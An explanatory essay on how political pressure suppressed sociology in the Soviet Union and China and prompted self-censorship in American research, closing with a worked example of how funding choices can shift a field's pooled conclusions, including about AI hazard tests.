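Fei confessed before the National People's Congress on 13 July. He said that he detested what he had done, and he thanked the party for educating people like him. The attacks continued, and on 2 August a newspaper printed a denunciation by Lin Yaohua, a colleague at Fei's institute who had himself written an admired study of Chinese rural life. Lin called Fei "sinister and detestable" and said that he had used his investigations as a pretext for spreading reactionary opinions. The philosopher Li Da accused him of practising the sociology of the "comprador" class, meaning Chinese agents of foreign business. Notes in King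 (1978), *The Development and Death of Chinese Academic Sociology*, show that the campaign lasted into October. The *People's Daily* reported a "conspiracy" to restore the old sociology on 30 August, and in September a Shanghai newspaper claimed to have found another in Fei's account of returning to a village he had studied. On 4 October Sun Benwen, who had written a two-volume sociology textbook, published an article against bringing back the "bourgeois" discipline.

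These denunciations are poor evidence of what Lin and Sun believed. Both had spent years doing the kind of work they were now condemning, and they had seen what was happening to Fei. Their articles were useful to the party because they came from experts, so a reader who didn't know about the pressure could take them as the profession's verdict on itself. Fei's confession was very probably preference falsification, since he took back his renunciation of his early work once the ban ended in 1979.

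Mao discussed Fei on 13 October. He said he had considerable respect for the talents of many rightists and had asked Fei whether he could change a bit. Mao complained that Fei had more than two hundred friends among senior intellectuals, and said he ought to find two hundred others among workers and peasants. The remark suggests that Mao worried about Fei's network as well as his ideas.

The government stripped Fei of his honours and barred him from teaching, research and publication. The other leaders of the campaign also lost their public careers. They were a tiny part of a purge that officially labelled 552,877 people as rightists. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Fei spent two and a half years in a political re-education camp. He later told an interviewer that he had considered suicide, and many people abroad thought he was dead. He reappeared in 1972 as a leading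 ethnologist, but he still had to call his earlier work bourgeois.

### Political science

The Chinese government also abolished political science in 1952. The discipline was small, with perhaps a hundred scholars nationwide and 300 to 500 graduates a year, but many universities taught it. Han (2026) counts 11 with political science departments in Shanghai alone by the early 1930s. The party distrusted the discipline because it had Western connections and its scholars compared and judged governments.

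Some universities reopened politics departments after 1960. The departments mainly taught Marxist-Leninist theory, so that China could answer its opponents in disputes among communist parties, and they hardly covered Chinese politics. After 1964, three of them took the more accurate name "international politics", although they concentrated on communist and national liberation movements.

Zhao Baoxu of Peking University later called the abolition a mistake in Zhao and Chu's *The Revival of Political Science in China*. Systematic study of politics had all but stopped for almost thirty years. Rudder's *Suspended Animation*, an editorial in an American political science journal, describes damage to both theory and research technique. Research techniques are hard to learn from books alone. Students need teachers who have designed surveys and seen them go wrong, and after a generation without students,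 few such teachers remained.

### Why studying society was more dangerous than studying atoms

A sociologist who found that peasants were worse off after a reform embarrassed the people who had ordered it, whereas a physicist whose results contradicted official philosophy embarrassed philosophers. Any peasant could also understand the sociologist's finding. Fei accepted collective farming in principle, but this made little difference, because once he claimed the right to say where it fell short, the party was no longer the only authority on its own success.

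Sociologists also had less to bargain with than the physicists who were building Stalin's bomb. Both governments believed they could learn about their people through their own officials, so they saw little need for independent scholars.

Another possible explanation is that China was imitating the Soviet Union, which accounts well for the timing in 1952. But imitation does not explain why Chinese officials crushed the campaign to restore sociology in 1957, when their Soviet counterparts were cautiously letting the subject back in. By then the party had heard what sociologists wanted to say about its policies. The purge was so broad, though, that the campaign might have failed even if Fei had never mentioned collective farms.

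The closures left outsiders knowing almost as little about Chinese society as Chinese scholars did. With few exceptions, foreign sociologists could not enter the country before the early 1970s, so they interviewed refugees in Hong Kong and searched newspapers and radio broadcasts. They learned much more from press reports about what the government wanted than about what had happened. According to *China Studies*, national population estimates made by adding up local reports typically had a margin of error of plus or minus 100 million people.

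## How did sociology return, and on what terms?

Sociology returned to the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and to China after Mao's. In both countries, its supporters won permission by persuading officials that the field could be useful to them.

### The Soviet revival

In 1953 the Soviet Academy of Sciences ignored an invitation to the world congress of sociology. When it was invited to the next congress, in Amsterdam in 1956, academics told their party supervisors that staying away would look like intellectual weakness and leave Third World delegates exposed to advocates of capitalism. *Famous and Forgotten* (Sokolov, 2017) describes how these arguments persuaded the officials to send twelve philosophers. The Soviet Sociological Association was founded in 1958, mainly because the International Sociological Association accepted delegations only from countries with a national association.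 The philosophers were weak debaters. The Soviet association's first head, Yuri Frantsev, soon handed it to his former student Gennady Ossipov, who had read widely in Western sociology.

Ossipov's generation had no sociologists to learn from. Most of its leaders were in their late twenties or early thirties, and they started surveying workers without knowing that Soviet researchers had run surveys in the 1920s. Senior party philosophers gave them political cover and took credit for their work.

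The young sociologists could also appeal to the government's claim that it ran society according to a scientific plan. A group in Leningrad argued that plans should include social targets, such as higher education levels or more stable marriages, and the 1977 constitution endorsed "plans of social development". Igor Kon's lectures on the sociology of personality drew more than 1,000 people at Leningrad University, and the university made him sign a paper accepting responsibility for any accident. In 1968 the Academy of Sciences opened an Institute of Concrete Social Research in Moscow under the economist Aleksei Rumyantsev. A 1970 directory lists 1,426 individual members of the Soviet association, which was then the world's second largest, after the American one.

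The label "concrete" meant that sociologists would leave theory alone. A 1971 article in the party journal *Kommunist* stated that historical materialism was the only true theory of historical development, and that sociologists would collect facts that helped to solve social problems and, in the end, confirmed the theory. Universities offered no undergraduate degree in sociology, and sociologists could not set up a centre for nationwide surveys. Vladimir Shlapentokh, who polled newspaper readers in the 1960s, recalls that he could ask what they disliked about *Pravda* but could not ask about private property, religion or the Communist Party (Shlapentokh, in *Lightening Strikes Leading Russian Sociologist Twice*).

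Sokolov argues that the party's claim to plan scientifically explains both why sociology grew so fast and why it kept getting into trouble. If the party had planned everything, any problem a sociologist found was the party's fault. Vladimir Yadov and Andrei Zdravomyslov tested the official prediction that people would come to care more about interesting work than about pay. At a large Leningrad plant, they found that engineers cared less about money than manual workers did. An official could take this as good news, since skilled jobs were supposed to replace unskilled ones. Yadov and Zdravomyslov escaped punishment, even though their finding also meant that the working class was further from communist ideals than the educated were.

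Boris Firsov was less lucky. In the early 1980s he analysed citizens' complaints for the Leningrad party committee. When the office of Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, asked for complaints about health care, Firsov supplied them, and he and his group lost the project the next day.

### The Levada affair

Yuri Levada headed a section of the new institute and was secretary of its party organisation. In 1969 the institute's bulletin printed about 1,000 copies of lectures he had given to journalism students at Moscow University. That November, speakers at the party's Academy of Social Sciences attacked the lectures at length.

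The charges appear in *«Дело Левады»* (2006), a collection of documents from personal and state archives. They mostly concern omissions, alleging that the lectures did not start from historical materialism, neglected class struggle, failed to criticise "bourgeois" theories and were too abstract to help build communism. Levada could have defended a disputed finding with evidence, but evidence could not answer the charge that he had left out the official theory.

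Levada's colleagues first tried to protect him. On 4 December the institute's party bureau gave him leave to revise the lectures, and Ossipov reported that the management wanted the political attacks on Levada rejected. Five days later an official from the district party committee told them that they had not condemned Levada's errors properly. Ossipov then proposed removing Levada as secretary, and the bureau agreed. When bureau members explained the decision to the staff, several accused them of abandoning their principles. By April 1970 Levada had also lost his university post and his title of professor.

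Shlapentokh remembers Levada as a hero who condemned the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in his lectures and several times refused to recant. But the minutes record him accepting all the "principled criticism" and agreeing that his punishment was justified. He had, however, told the November meeting that he rejected the political accusations, and he admitted mainly to careless wording and a lack of system. He seems to have admitted scholarly faults to avoid admitting disloyalty. In its resolution, the party blurred this distinction by stating that he had accepted the criticism "wholly and completely".

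The institute survived for a while. In October 1971 Levada still ran a section of 13 people, and Ossipov praised their work while pressing him to finish a critique of structural functionalism, an American theory of society. Higher authorities were asking for the critique. But an anonymous letter had accused the institute of political laxity and, in coded language, of employing too many Jews, and it reached Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. In 1972 the hardliner Mikhail Rutkevich replaced Rumyantsev, and most department heads lost their posts.

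The discipline went on growing after the purge. *Soviet and Post-Soviet Sociology*, an encyclopedia article, describes new laboratories in factories, a professional journal founded in 1974 and an association with about 8,500 individual members by the late 1980s. A figure like that says little about a field's independence. Official guidance told sociologists to design their projects "in collaboration with the administration" of the places they studied, according to *Is Sociology the Same Discipline in Russia and France?*

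### From a secret report to opinion polls

In 1983 Tatyana Zaslavskaya, a sociologist in Novosibirsk, presented a paper on the failings of the Soviet economy. She argued that economic reform had poor prospects without political change. Many people later thought the party had commissioned the paper. *Tatiana Zaslavskaya* (Shalin, 1990) reports a talk at Harvard in which she said that she had written it for a scholarly seminar and that its ideas had been in circulation since the late 1970s.

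The seminar was closed to outsiders and the organisers numbered each copy of the paper, but one copy reached the West. *Prélude à la perestroïka* (Mendras and Vernet-Straggiotti, 1993) recounts that the authorities banned the paper, but the *Washington Post* published passages. openDemocracy's *Tatyana Zaslavskaya's moment* adds that the regime sent KGB agents to Zaslavskaya's institute. She received a party reprimand and entered hospital with heart trouble, which she believed had saved her from worse.

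Three years later Zaslavskaya was president of the Soviet Sociological Association. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted evidence and allies for his reforms. In 1987 the government created a national centre for public opinion research. Zaslavskaya was its first director, and Levada succeeded her. Its staff soon asked the questions that Shlapentokh had not been allowed to ask, including whether one-party rule had caused the country's problems. In one poll that Shalin reports, 94 percent of respondents blamed the Communist Party for the crisis.

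Officials could find sociology useful and still ignore inconvenient advice. Gorbachev regularly received the centre's data, and Shalin thinks that polls showing growing support for markets helped persuade him to speed up economic reform. But according to *Soviet and Post-Soviet Sociology*, he had launched a disastrous anti-alcohol campaign despite unanimous objections from social scientists.

Zaslavskaya called sociology "a tool of perestroika", Gorbachev's programme of reform. Shalin asked her what sociologists would do if Gorbachev or a successor sided with the conservatives, and she gave no direct answer. In 2003 Vladimir Putin's government announced that it would turn the polling centre into a company, keep most of the shares and appoint a new board. Levada's polls had found strong support for Putin, but they had also found that 57 percent of Russians wanted a negotiated end to the war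 in Chechnya. Levada and his staff left and were able to found their own polling organisation because Russia by then had private clients who would pay for surveys, an option Levada had not had in 1972.

### China starts again

Mao died in 1976, and the reformers who gained control of the party wanted economic growth. By 1978 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had 18 research institutes, on subjects from archaeology to world economics, but none on sociology. *Recent Developments in Chinese Social Science, 1977–79* (1979) notes that by the following spring newspapers were reporting a sociology institute. On 16 March 1979 the party sponsored a new Chinese Sociological Association, with Fei Xiaotong as president.

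Two weeks later Deng Xiaoping told a party conference that China had neglected political science, law, sociology and the study of world politics for many years and had to catch up quickly. In the same speech he laid down four principles that nobody, including sociologists, was to challenge. Among them were the leadership of the Communist Party and the authority of Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

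Fei knew that his position depended on obeying the party, to which he did not belong. Cao and colleagues report that he named Marxism as sociology's guiding theory and Mao's "field investigation" as its main method. He may have chosen Mao's method to protect his own work, as he had been doing fieldwork in villages since the 1930s and could now continue it in Mao's name. He went on to study small market towns in Jiangsu province.

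The most urgent need was for teachers, because no Chinese university had taught sociology since 1952. In 1980–81 Nankai University ran a one-year course to train instructors. The party checked recruits' political backgrounds, and programmes chose people with intensive training in Marxism. Shanghai University opened the first new department in 1980 and awarded the first bachelor's degrees in 1984.

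Unlike the Soviet Union, China could still call on some of its older scholars. Besides Fei, they included Yuan Fang, whom the authorities had sent to do forced labour in 1957. Yuan became the association's second president and, in 1984, head of sociology at Peking University. Lei Jieqiong, who had studied in California in the early 1930s, promoted a survey of families in five cities and became a vice mayor of Beijing. Their survival probably made the rebuilding faster, but they had spent decades cut off from foreign research. *Theoretical Dislocation and Juxtaposition* (He, 2025) describes an odd result, in which Chinese sociologists of the 1980s took Max Weber as a guide to rebuilding their field while literary scholars were importing newer theories that condemned him for his view of Asia.

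### Why surveys won

The first three sociological research projects the government approved ran between 1981 and 1986. In *The Politics of Rebuilding Chinese Sociology in 1980s*, Hsiung (2017) examined the lectures, reports and essays connected with these projects to learn why sociologists favored statistics over qualitative work, such as long interviews and observation. She concludes that questionnaires from the West gave the discipline an identity and that producing "useful" knowledge gave it legitimacy.

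Statistics had also been politically safer than sociology. *Sociology in China* reports that when the government closed sociology departments in 1952, it moved some of their staff to statistics departments. Officials accepted counting but rejected sociological theory and applied research. Questionnaires are also easier for a nervous government to control than long conversations with peasants, because officials can read the questions in advance and strike some out, while a peasant may bring up subjects nobody planned to discuss. Fei had made his name with such conversations, so the discipline returned under his leadership but moved away from his best-known method.

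Sociologists may also have had good scientific reasons for choosing surveys. Studying a country of a billion people requires large samples, and China had almost no recent data of this kind. Hsiung's study shows how the political situation favoured surveys, but it cannot show what sociologists would have chosen in a different situation.

### Growth, and the tightening since 2012

The revival produced a large discipline. Cao and colleagues count more than 6,000 professional sociologists in China in 2015 and 41 doctoral programmes in 2023, and they rank Chinese sociology second only to American sociology. They also praise its empirical research and increasingly sophisticated methods. Controls tightened after the massacre of June 1989 but loosened again in the 1990s, when universities hired some critical scholars from outside academia. Sociologists gained influence by supplying data and advice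 to a government that was rapidly changing the country.

Sociology returned on the condition that it serve a narrow purpose. Zheng Hangsheng, one of Fei's successors, held that criticising society would harm sociology in China. He wanted sociologists to contribute to development and document the party's achievements. His advice was prudent, given what had happened to Fei in 1957.

Cao and colleagues say a reversal began in 2012, when Xi Jinping became party leader. University party committees, which used to support presidents and deans, now direct them. The party has banned seven areas of "Western thinking" from classrooms, and selected students report lecturers who depart from the official line. In 2020 Xi called for a "socialist sociology with distinctive Chinese characteristics", and two years later he asked scholars to build an "independent knowledge system" for China. The party can encourage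 such work through the national social science fund, which suggests topics to applicants, and through research centres devoted to Xi's thought.

It is reasonable to want theories that fit Chinese experience, an idea Chinese sociologists debated in the 1930s, and a list of suggested topics is an ordinary way to steer research. But Cao and colleagues' evidence points to something worse. They find that during three years of the zero-COVID policy, which confined millions of people to their homes, no Chinese sociology journal published an article questioning the policy's harmful or morally doubtful aspects. They also describe how authors now write of "social disparity" instead of inequality, and call the exploitation of migrant workers a "population dividend".

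They list fields they consider at risk of extinction, including feminist sociology, criminology and the study of social movements. The list rests on their judgement, and they are open opponents of Xi's government who expect Chinese sociology to become sociology "in name only". They also cite a count of papers on sexual harassment published over fifty years, with more than 5,320 in English and 122 in Chinese. Authors in many countries write in English, and China had no sociology for part of that period, so the count shows neglect but not how much of it is due to censorship or to the years since 2012.

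Cao and colleagues also describe sociologists who "cooperate to resist", obeying in public to keep their jobs while holding on to their own views. If many do so, the field could recover faster than it did after 1979, because thousands of people would still know how to run a study.

### How long recovery took, and what it cost

China had no sociology departments for 28 years and awarded its first new doctorate in the subject in 1988, 36 years after the closures. In the Soviet Union, sociology had an official association again about two decades after the discipline disappeared, but universities offered almost no undergraduate training in it until 1989, more than half a century after the disappearance. The Soviet ban on genetics, by comparison, lasted 17 years.

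In both countries, sociology returned after a change of leader, but that did not guarantee lasting freedom. Khrushchev's successors purged the Moscow institute, and Xi tightened controls that his predecessors had relaxed. Foreign contacts helped because they gave officials a reason to care about prestige and supplied books and methods. Surviving scholars were an advantage, but the Soviet revival shows that a discipline can restart without them. Sociologists in both countries gained ground by offering the state useful facts, and they left the general theory of society to the party.

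Sokolov measured part of the damage by looking at which works by six leading Soviet sociologists Russian scholars cite today. For each sociologist he calculated a median year, with half the citations going to works published before it and half to works published after. It was 1988 for Kon and between 1995 and 2000 for the other five, although they had made their names in the 1960s. Two prominent scholars of similar age in other fields had earlier median years than those five, 1989 for a historian of the Middle Ages and 1983 for a linguist.

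Part of the explanation is that the society these sociologists had studied no longer existed. The comparison group is also small, at only two scholars. Sokolov accepts that the sociologists' research was mostly empirical and tied to problems such as staff turnover in Soviet factories. But he thinks that neither they nor their audience valued theory much, because they admired the difficult work of revealing facts that officials wanted hidden. Russian sociologists continued to honour these researchers as heroes after largely ceasing to read their Soviet work.

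## How much do researchers change their work when no topic is banned?

American researchers have seldom been treated as Fei Xiaotong or Yuri Levada were. More often, politicians have attacked their grants, withheld money or objected to their vocabulary, but left them free to publish. Such pressure works mainly through self-censorship. Researchers drop or reword work to avoid trouble they expect, without being ordered to.

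### Social scientists in the McCarthy years

In 1954 Robert Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, declared that the whole American teaching profession was intimidated. Investigators had spent years questioning professors about communism. Hutchins ran the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties foundation, which paid the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to test the claim. Interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges in the spring of 1955 (Tiede, 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*). Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens published the results in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*.

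They found less fear than the fund had expected. According to Swanson (1959), in *A New Study Shows What Happened*, 47 percent of the professors counted as worried, for example because a student might pass on a warped version of their political views. Only 22 percent counted as cautious, meaning that they took at least two of five precautions:

- making it clear that they held no extreme political views
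- avoiding opinions or activities that might embarrass the college
- taking more care when discussing politics with colleagues
- taking more care not to send students to controversial reading
- toning down their writing

Almost half, 48 percent, were neither worried nor cautious.

The teachers who worried had reason to. Lazarsfeld counted 990 incidents in which someone had threatened a teacher's career on grounds other than incompetence. More than half concerned politics, and 18 percent of all incidents ended in dismissal. Caution was least common at the best colleges (19 percent) and most common at those just below them (27 percent). Samuel Stouffer, a sociologist who advised on the survey and had himself come under suspicion, suggested that administrators at the best colleges protected their staff. Lazarsfeld and Thielens liked the idea but had no measure of how administrators behaved.

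They also had no earlier survey to compare theirs with, so they couldn't say how much of this caution was new. Tiede notes that two eminent reviewers read the same figures and disagreed about whether Hutchins had been right. Most of the five precautions concern conversation, teaching and reputation, so the number a professor took doesn't show whether they moved to a safer research subject.

Such percentages mean little by themselves, as a later comparison shows. FIRE's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), a survey by an American free-speech group, repeated the question about toning down one's writing and found that 35 percent of faculty had recently done so, compared with 9 percent in 1955. But professors now write far more, including emails and social media posts, as an article on the history site Bunk points out. They therefore have many more occasions to tone something down.

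### Firearm research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1996 Congress attached the Dickey Amendment to a spending bill. It barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, from using its funds "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not forbid research, but Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had devoted to firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, and federal health funding for the subject nearly stopped. By 2011 similar wording applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of American medical research.

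*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured American papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in the relevant fields. The share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996 and then levelled off. From 2002 to 2011 it fell by about 8 percent a year, a total drop of more than half. It then grew by 20 percent a year until 2018.

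Growth stopped in the year of the amendment. It makes sense that the decline came later, because researchers were still publishing projects that already had money. The recovery is harder to explain by funding, since the CDC and NIH resumed even limited support only in 2019. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told health agencies in a memorandum that the amendment allowed research. The NIH first used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement that year, but it paid for only a handful of studies. The National Institute of Justice, which studies crime, had kept funding firearm research throughout. Public alarm and other funders probably did more for the recovery than federal health money.

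Pressure on the CDC alone does not easily explain the decline. The steepest statistically significant drop, almost 10 percent a year, was in the social and behavioural sciences, although Congress had aimed the amendment at a health agency. Chien and colleagues also had no comparison topic that had kept its funding, so they could not rule out a general loss of interest in guns.

Funding did eventually come. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) count about $54 million a year in grants from five agencies between 2020 and 2022, nearly all of it from the NIH and CDC. But *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* quotes a judgement that the funding gap had left the field's data scattered and fit only for narrow studies. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* questions whether more money will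 necessarily produce more firearm researchers. Chinese sociologists faced a similar problem in 1979, when they were allowed to teach but had hardly any teachers.

The Dickey Amendment shows that a vague restriction can stop research that its text allows. It is weaker evidence of self-censorship, because Congress cut the funding for that research at the same time.

### Health researchers whose grants survived

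A dispute in 2003 comes closer to testing the effect of fear alone. That July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. In October, a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and cancelled none.

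Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked the 162 researchers involved what they had done since. She interviewed 30 of them, and 82 answered a survey in 2006. Of the survey respondents, 51 percent said they had removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from later NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

About a quarter went further than rewording. Seven percent reframed their studies, including one who switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. Another 17 percent dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who moved abroad and another who left academic research.

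Most of the rewording was meant to disguise the research, like the official language in which Chinese physicists had presented their stratons. The researchers said NIH project officers often recommended it. That advice may explain why over half of the researchers thought the NIH had become less likely to fund work on sexual behaviour, while only a third thought their own chances had fallen. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again. Some felt proud to be on the list and more determined to finish their work, but they too censored themselves.

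Kempner acknowledges that her study relied on people's memories of events two or three years earlier and had no comparison group of researchers who were not on the list. Half of the people she approached did not complete the survey. Three said they declined because they feared a subpoena, while others were eager to talk, so the results could be biased in either direction. The percentages describe people whom politicians or activists had singled out, so they can't be assumed to hold for health researchers in general.

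The rewording also made her findings harder to check. Researchers had removed the words that revealed their topic from titles and abstracts, so nobody could search the NIH's grant database for those words to see whether funding for sexuality research had fallen.

### Economists and the flagged words

In January 2025 the US government began screening research grants under executive orders against diversity programmes and "gender ideology". The following month, news outlets reported that agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CDC were checking documents for flagged words. A published compilation lists 197 of them, including "racial justice", "climate crisis", "women", "bias", "political" and "Gulf of Mexico". The compilation was never official, but NSF staff reportedly used a list that closely followed an appendix to an October 2024 Senate committee report. Using a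 flagged word did not automatically end a grant, but by January 2026 the NSF had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 of them.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses these events to study economists. It covers 28,081 working papers from three series, dated January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so the papers show what they were writing at the time, without years of delay or an editor's influence.

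The government's pressure reached every American university at once, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Rohner and colleagues therefore compared universities by their dependence on federal money. They called a university highly dependent if the federal share of its research spending was above the American median, and they classed an American paper as high-dependence if at least half its authors worked at such universities. This gave 7,621 high-dependence papers and 7,401 low-dependence ones. Their basic calculation is a difference between two differences:

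effect = (high-dependence share after − before) − (low-dependence share after − before)

The "share" is the percentage of papers whose abstracts use a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. A language model judged whether each word had such a connection, because in economics "equity" often means company stock and "bias" a statistical error. The sorting seems to have worked fairly well, since 35 percent of the papers it linked to gender carried the authors' own subject code for the economics of gender, against 0.3 percent of other papers.

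After the policy change, the share of papers using flagged words in these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points at highly dependent universities relative to the others. If the policy had had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty (p = 0.052). Pooling the years before and after the change gives a fall of 2.7 points (p = 0.025). Over the whole period, about 12 percent of papers from highly dependent universities used flagged words this way, so the relative fall was roughly a fifth of that share.

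The number of papers using flagged words in these contexts rose in 2024 and 2025 to more than 500 a year across the whole collection, so the change was not a collapse. The share at less dependent American universities may have risen slightly, which would account for part of the gap.

The result also depends on which authors count as exposed. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classed them by their own university before 2025, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.22). When they followed the same authors but classed each paper by its team, the difference was 2.7 points again (p = 0.047). Classing by team suits the outcome because co-authors share an abstract, but authors choose their teams. An economist might write a paper about race with colleagues at a less dependent university and one about interest rates with the rest.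 Authors showed no statistically significant shift between the two kinds of team, but they may still have moved their sensitive projects.

High-dependence American papers fell by 3 points relative to British papers (p = 0.068), while low-dependence American papers did not change. But when authors were classed by their own universities, American economists as a whole used fewer flagged words relative to British economists. If economists at less dependent universities also became cautious, a comparison within the United States would understate the response.

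Several checks support the main estimate. Rohner and colleagues randomly reassigned the universities' labels 100,000 times, and fewer than one in twenty reassignments produced a gap as large as the real one. The estimate also changed little when they added hundreds of words from the Senate appendix or accounted for the politics of each university's state. However, the share of abstracts containing any flagged word, in any sense, did not fall. Rohner and colleagues attribute this to the words' many technical uses, but it means that the main result relies on the language model's sorting. In the full texts, which they did not sort this way, the share of papers that used flagged words most densely fell by 2 points, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.097).

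### Fear or lost grants?

Losing a grant can end a project, which would reduce the number of papers on a topic even if no one censored themselves. Rohner and colleagues think this explains little of the decline they found. Only 17.7 percent of the American papers acknowledge federal agency funding, and the decline remains when those papers are excluded. Officials screened grants and agency documents, but this gave them no control over working papers.

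Universities were also changing their own policies, for instance by closing diversity offices or deleting diversity language from their websites, but controlling for these changes barely altered the estimate. At the 53 universities in the sample that announced a hiring freeze, layoffs or fewer doctoral places, flagged words did not become even rarer after the announcement. At nine universities where the government froze or cancelled funding for the whole institution, the use of flagged words may have fallen by a further 1.7 points, but this fall was not statistically significant.

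Self-censorship is therefore the most plausible explanation, though Rohner and colleagues inferred it by ruling out other explanations and did not ask economists about their motives. They concede that public records would miss private advice from a dean or a grants office. An economist with no federal grant may also want one next year, or may not want to put a colleague's grant at risk.

The evidence is mixed on whether junior researchers, who have the most to lose, are more careful than senior ones. Lazarsfeld found that younger and untenured professors were more worried and cautious. Rohner and colleagues found no clear difference between senior and junior economists. Kempner found no difference by seniority or tenure, but her sample was too small to settle the matter.

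### A handful of software engineers

Evidence from software engineering is much thinner. Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, searched 280 responses to a survey about the future of their field. Only a handful of people mentioned political pressure, and one of them complained that some conferences pushed a "usually woke" agenda, which is pressure from the other side. The survey didn't ask about political pressure, so the others' silence shows little about whether they had experienced it.

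The paper also describes three cases, chosen because they showed political pressure. In one, an editor at a journal with an American publisher asked European researchers to soften passages about diversity in their submitted paper. He cited an executive order on government programmes. The order had no authority over what a journal could print, but he worried that a tax-exempt publisher might still get into trouble. The researchers refused and later published elsewhere. If they had agreed, readers would have had no way of knowing that the paper had been softened.

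In the other cases, a conference moved after its host university objected to its diversity scholarships, and a project on making software work for both women and men lost two NSF grants. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also report that Google Scholar listed about 36,700 publications on diversity in software engineering for 2024 and 33,000 for 2025, a 10 percent drop after several years of growth. These are rough search totals, and the 2025 figure may rise as Google adds more papers. The editor's letter is better evidence because it shows an order affecting a text that the order did not cover.

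### Changed words and changed questions

Kempner's survey is the clearest evidence that researchers change their wording more readily than their questions, since about twice as many people reported rewording as made changes beyond wording. Changes in wording and changes in questions are harder to separate among economists. About half of the relative fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but the estimate for those papers was not statistically significant on its own. A paper that kept its question but dropped every flagged word from its abstract would also count towards the fall.

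Rohner and colleagues tried to get around this by having the language model judge each abstract's topic without reference to the list. Economists at highly dependent universities seem to have dropped listed words but kept writing about the environment, although only 44 of their papers from 2025 onwards used a listed word in that context. The list omits much environmental vocabulary, so an author could avoid the listed words and still write clearly about the climate. It is much harder to write about women's wages without the word "women". For gender and race, therefore, the study cannot show whether economists changed their wording or their research questions.

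Researchers changed their work more when the pressure fell on them more directly. About one in six health researchers who had seen their own grants on a list said they had dropped or not renewed a study. Among economists, most of whose papers acknowledged no federal money, the measured change was a few points. That average could reflect slight caution among many people or a sharp change among a few. Small shifts can also add up when many researchers make them in the same direction.

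Researchers were also under pressure before 2025. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports that right-leaning academics censor themselves more than left-leaning ones, and that many academics say they would discriminate against conservatives in hiring, grants and publication. Rohner and colleagues measured a change from what economists wrote before 2025, but they cannot say how much that earlier writing was already distorted, or in which direction. Some of the fall might therefore come from authors who no longer felt obliged to mention a fashionable subject.

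These studies looked at what researchers feared, which words they used or which topics they chose. None tested whether researchers had changed their conclusions. An economist who kept writing about race but left out an awkward result would have counted as unaffected, as would a student who chose another field before writing anything. None of the studies covers AI safety researchers, although the US government has changed the terms it offers its partners in that field too.

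## How can a field's conclusions shift when no researcher lies?

Even if every researcher reports honestly, a patron can influence which methods spread, which results outsiders hear about and who is willing to speak. Philosophers and social scientists have built simple mathematical models that show under what conditions these effects can occur, but only evidence from real fields can show that they have occurred.

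### Selection by funding

In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because an irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces the mistake to how drug companies chose whom to fund. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Joel Morganroth and others counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The companies paid for heartbeat studies, so Morganroth and like-minded researchers could publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on government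 advisory panels. Counting irregular heartbeats gradually became the usual test, even among researchers with no company money.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he took the companies' money, and many industry-funded researchers later helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. The companies did not need to corrupt anyone. When Robert Winkle, a researcher they funded, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, they cancelled his contracts.

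An invented example shows how quickly this can change a field. Suppose half the laboratories that examine AI models use test A, which finds a hazard in 60 percent of trials, and half use test B, which finds one in 20 percent. All the laboratories run the same number of trials and report every result. A patron who likes reassuring results funds the B laboratories, so that their number grows 1.3 times as fast per round as the number of A laboratories. After n rounds:

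B's share = 1.3ⁿ / (1 + 1.3ⁿ)

pooled hazard rate = 60% × A's share + 20% × B's share

| Rounds | B's share of laboratories | Pooled hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 79% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 93% | 22.7% |

The AI models are as dangerous as before, and no laboratory has changed its method, but anyone who averages the published results will conclude that the danger has fallen by more than 40 percent. A patron who preferred alarming results could fund the A laboratories instead, and the pooled rate would rise to 57.3 percent after ten rounds. The example does not show which test is better. If test A raises many false alarms, the patron of test B may even be improving the field.

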